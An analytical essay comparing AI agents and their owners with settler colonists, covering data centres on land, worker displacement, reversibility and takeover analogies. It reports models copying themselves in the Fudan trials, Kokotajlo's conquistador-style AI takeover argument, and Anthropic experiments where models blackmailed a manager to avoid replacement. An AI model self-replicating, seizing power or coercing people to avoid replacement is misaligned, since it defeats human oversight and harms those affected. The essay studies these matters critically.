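In December 2023, officials in Prince William County, Virginia, approved up to 37 data centres on about 2,100 acres next to a Civil War battlefield. Many of the landowners had asked for this because developers were offering far more than the land was worth for farms or houses. Other residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not given proper public notice. Local people were on both sides, and unlike Kulin families in 1835, those who objected could go to court.

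The supply of land in Victoria was also fixed, whereas companies can increase the supply of electricity by building more power stations. This takes years, and until then more power for one user can mean higher prices for another. Competition for a shared resource therefore already exists, but it is mostly local and mostly over electricity.

It is harder to create more positions of authority than to build more power stations. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, although the appointment was largely symbolic and Rama remained legally responsible for Diella. But if agents took over junior posts in ministries, courts and newspapers, these institutions too would run short of experienced people.

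### Immigration and copying

The number of colonists in Port Phillip doubled about every 21 months between 1836 and 1851. Nearly all of them had to survive a sea voyage or be born and grow up in the colony. A trained AI model is a set of files that a company can copy in minutes. The number of agents the company can run depends mainly on its chips, and Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had been doubling about every ten months.

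Better software can increase the number of agents without new chips. If a company runs one agent on each of its 100,000 chips and engineers release a version that needs half as much computing power, the company can run 200,000 agents the same day. It can also shut them all down the next day, so the number of agents is a less useful measure than the amount of work they do.

Settlers decided for themselves to emigrate and have children, but companies decide how many agents to run, though this might change. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported giving two openly available models software tools and telling them to copy themselves. One produced a working copy in five of ten trials and the other in nine. However, the copies ran on the same computer as the originals. An agent spreading without permission would also have to find other computers and either pay for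 them or break into them. Agents can multiply faster than the settlers of any colony, but so far their growth has mainly increased their owners' capacity.

### Replacement without hatred

Wolfe's squatters didn't need a plan or any particular hatred of native people to displace them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes a similar claim by Kulveit and colleagues, that people could lose influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by machines. Managers at an insurance company may like their claims clerks and still replace them with AI to keep up with a rival.

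A Georgia squatter benefited only when the Cherokee family had left its farm, whereas the insurance company benefits as soon as it stops paying the clerk, whether or not she stays in town. The company would have reason to want her gone only if she occupied something else it needed, such as a site near a power line, or if she and her neighbours kept voting against its plans.

Like the settlers, AI agents may act without malice, but their employers mostly lack the settlers' reason for removing people. If competition drives employers to replace workers, public agencies and companies with few rivals should do so more slowly than companies in crowded markets. Researchers could check this, and finding that monopolies replace staff just as fast would count against the explanation.

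### What gets taken

A clerk who loses her job to an AI agent keeps her house, savings and vote. The job wasn't stolen from her, because she never owned it. But dispossession can include losing a means of living other than land, and for most people in rich countries that means a wage. If the clerk misses her mortgage payments a year later, she may lose the house too, much as some of the Indonesian highlanders Tania Li studied lost their plots to debt.

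Owners can also be forced to give up land to supply data centres. The power company PSEG wants to build a 67-mile transmission line across three Maryland counties, partly because of growing demand from data centres in northern Virginia. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered more than a hundred landowners to admit the company's surveyors, whom they had refused entry. If Maryland approves the line, the company can force owners to sell it a right of way. They would receive compensation, and most could go on farming beneath the wires, so the comparison with a Cherokee farm is weak.

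AI agents therefore seize little from workers. "Displacement" describes what happens to workers better than "dispossession", which would suggest that someone else now holds what they used to own.

### Whether the change can be undone

Australia's settler majority is permanent, but an employer that replaces workers with AI agents can reverse the decision without expelling anyone. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. Call volumes were rising, staff had to work overtime, and their union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal. The bank apologised within weeks and let the workers keep their jobs.

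Reversal was easy there because the workers had not yet left and knew what to do. Budzyń and colleagues found signs in 2025 that skills can fade even while people remain in their jobs. They studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study didn't assign patients at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall. A hospital that had stopped training doctors for this work altogether would find it much harder to return to working without AI.

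A particular AI model rarely lasts as long as a settler family. Companies replace models every year or two, and the new version takes over the same tasks. But an arrangement in which no person does those tasks might become permanent. For now it can usually be reversed, but each year without trained people makes reversing it slower and more expensive.

### Agents as the settlers

The boldest comparison treats agents as the newcomers who take over. At Davos, Harari told the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies in the north. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it for themselves. Harari thought leaders who want AI to fight their wars were making Vortigern's mistake, because they still saw AI as a tool.

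Digital Watch reports that Harari called the story "part myth, part history". The main account, by the sixth-century monk Gildas, is closer to a sermon than a chronicle. Genetic evidence does support large-scale settlement. Gretzinger and colleagues reported in 2022 that up to three-quarters of the ancestry of people buried in early medieval eastern and southern England came from across the North Sea. But the migrants included families as well as soldiers, and many married local people. Part of what Harari's story attributes to a single betrayal was migration over generations.

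Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used a different set of conquerors in a 2020 post on Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave soon afterwards, he argued that an AI system could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined. The conquerors had better weapons than their opponents in the Americas, but not overwhelmingly better. They won by persuading people to obey them. Each victory brought new allies for the next battle, and he put the native share of Cortés's army at 98 per cent.

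This makes a takeover by a small force more believable, but it is weak evidence about whether the losers would then be replaced. A participant in the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spanish left many native rulers in place, worked through them and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. That is exploitation colonialism, and the Spanish needed it partly because they were few and at first did not speak the local languages. AI systems already handle the world's major languages, so an AI system that took power would need human intermediaries less than Cortés did. Disease killed far more native people than the conquerors did, and it has no obvious counterpart in the AI case.

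Comparing AI agents to settlers requires that the agents have aims of their own and could keep what they gained. The comparison fits agents that may exist in the future much better than software an insurance company uses today.

### Their owners as the settlers

A company's owners already have aims, property and lawyers. In *Black and Brown People Are Not Coming to Replace You* (2026), Ibram X. Kendi, an American historian of racism, focuses on owners. He accuses AI investors such as Elon Musk of trying to distract the public from the harm AI will do by promoting "great replacement theory", the conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white people with immigrants. Musk owns an AI company and has promoted the theory on X, the social network he also owns, but this doesn't show that he promotes it to protect his AI business. Kendi himself presents the connection as a suspicion.

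Indigenous people have a more literal reason to connect AI companies with settlers. In January 2025 Sheldon Sunshine, chief of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, wrote to the premier of Alberta to oppose a planned 7.5-gigawatt data centre complex. He said it would stand on his people's traditional territory and that nobody had properly consulted them. The company building it would be a new user of land in an existing settler society. *Robots Behaving Badly* (2026), which takes an Indigenous perspective, likewise describes AI as embedded in settler colonialism and rejects the claim that its spread is inevitable.

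The same connection can matter where no land is at stake. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) argues that the inequality between Indigenous and other Canadians comes from settler colonialism itself, not simply from biased individuals. Suppose a bank's software correctly predicts that people on a poor reserve will often miss loan payments. Removing errors from its data would not help them, because the prediction reflects poverty caused by the loss of their land.

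The owners of AI companies differ from settlers because most already belong to the society in question and have no need to move. Highland landlords in Scotland, who were not settlers but owned the land, are a closer match. During the Napoleonic Wars, landlords on the west coast profited from tenants who gathered and burned kelp, a seaweed that yielded chemicals for making glass and soap. These landlords supported a law of 1803 that made emigration more expensive. When kelp prices collapsed in the 1820s and sheep became more profitable, many of the same estates evicted their tenants, leased the land to sheep farmers and sometimes paid the tenants' passage to Canada.

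### Agents as imported workers

Planters in Fiji and Queensland imported workers to avoid relying on native people. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns for tighter control of technology, compares AI to imported labour, calling it "millions of new digital immigrants" who work at superhuman speed for less than the minimum wage (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Harari also called AI systems immigrants, and said they would probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China.

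This casting fits the present best in one respect, because it has employers making the decision, as they do now. It also explains how local workers can lose their bargaining power without anyone wanting their land. But human immigrants spend much of their pay where they live, on rent, food and haircuts, which gives other people work. An AI agent buys none of these things, and the fee for it goes to the company that supplies it, often in another country.

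Imported workers could also become a permanent political force. About 60,000 Indians went to Fiji under indenture between 1879 and 1916. By the mid-1940s Indians outnumbered Fijians, and in 1987 soldiers overthrew an elected government that relied heavily on Indian votes. Fijians had nevertheless kept most of the land. Although the plantations had not needed their labour, cane growers still needed their land, and many Fijians received rent from Indian growers. AI agents cannot vote, so the political part of this history has no present counterpart, but the part about land suggests that people without paid work would most need to keep their property.

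### Neither used nor removed

In the model of the coloniser's choice, people face neglect when neither their work nor their land is worth much to anyone more powerful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* lists indifference, mutual benefit and avoidance of conflict as three common, non-catastrophic outcomes between powerful agents with different goals. The paper is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fable of sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant. But its argument applies only where both sides are powerful, and people whom nobody needed might not be powerful.

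The Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, show that a people's survival can depend on whether outsiders want their land. In 1858 the British built a penal colony at Port Blair, where the Great Andamanese lived. Disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from probably several thousand to 19 by 1961. The Sentinelese still live on a small island nearby that nobody had much use for, and India forbids outsiders to approach. They can survive being left alone because they hunt, fish and gather their own food. Neglect would be far more dangerous for most people today, because a city dweller who lost her income would starve if shops and governments left her alone.

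It could also end when someone found a use for the land. Commenters on an online post of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues debated whether law would prevent this. One argued that laws could protect people from stronger AI systems, as they already protect individuals from the much greater power of society. Ian Turner answered that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat.

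Native nations are a better comparison than dolphins, since they could sign treaties and argue in court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. The Cherokee still lost their land, because the president and Congress wanted them removed. Law helped only when people with power were willing to enforce it, although such rulings could still matter generations later.

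### Objections to the comparison

Comparing software to settlers can make colonial violence seem smaller than it was. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), which finds colonial patterns in the AI industry, warns against diminishing the depth of past traumas. The warning is fair, because office workers replaced by chatbots have not had their families killed, as victims of settlers did. A comparison that is useful for studying economic incentives may still be offensive as a description of what people suffered.

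A deeper objection comes from Eve Tuck, an Unangax̂ scholar, and K. Wayne Yang, whose 2012 essay *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* long predates AI agents. They argued that people who apply the language of colonisation to other injustices often avoid its original demand, the return of Indigenous land. Comparing AI agents with settlers risks letting the descendants of settlers cast themselves as the natives. For example, an accountant in Melbourne who loses her job to an agent may own a house on Kulin land. The comparison can meet this objection only if it is limited to how replacement works and does not give the accountant a share in Indigenous people's claims.

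Another problem with calling AIs immigrants is that it repeats the usual complaints about human immigrants. Harari said he was not sure that human immigrants always take jobs, change cultures or prove disloyal, but that AI immigrants definitely would. Listeners may remember the stereotype better than his doubt about it.

The comparison can also attribute to software a will it may not have. Harari said that AI agents had shown they could acquire "the will to survive", although he also said that they have no mind and that there is no evidence they feel anything. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies acted as agents in a fictional firm and often tried to blackmail a manager who planned to replace them. Such behaviour could be dangerous whatever its cause, but the scenario was designed to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and the results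 don't establish a lasting desire to survive, let alone for territory. Company owners already have the motives the comparison depends on, so anyone who uses it should say whether the supposed settler is the software or its owners.
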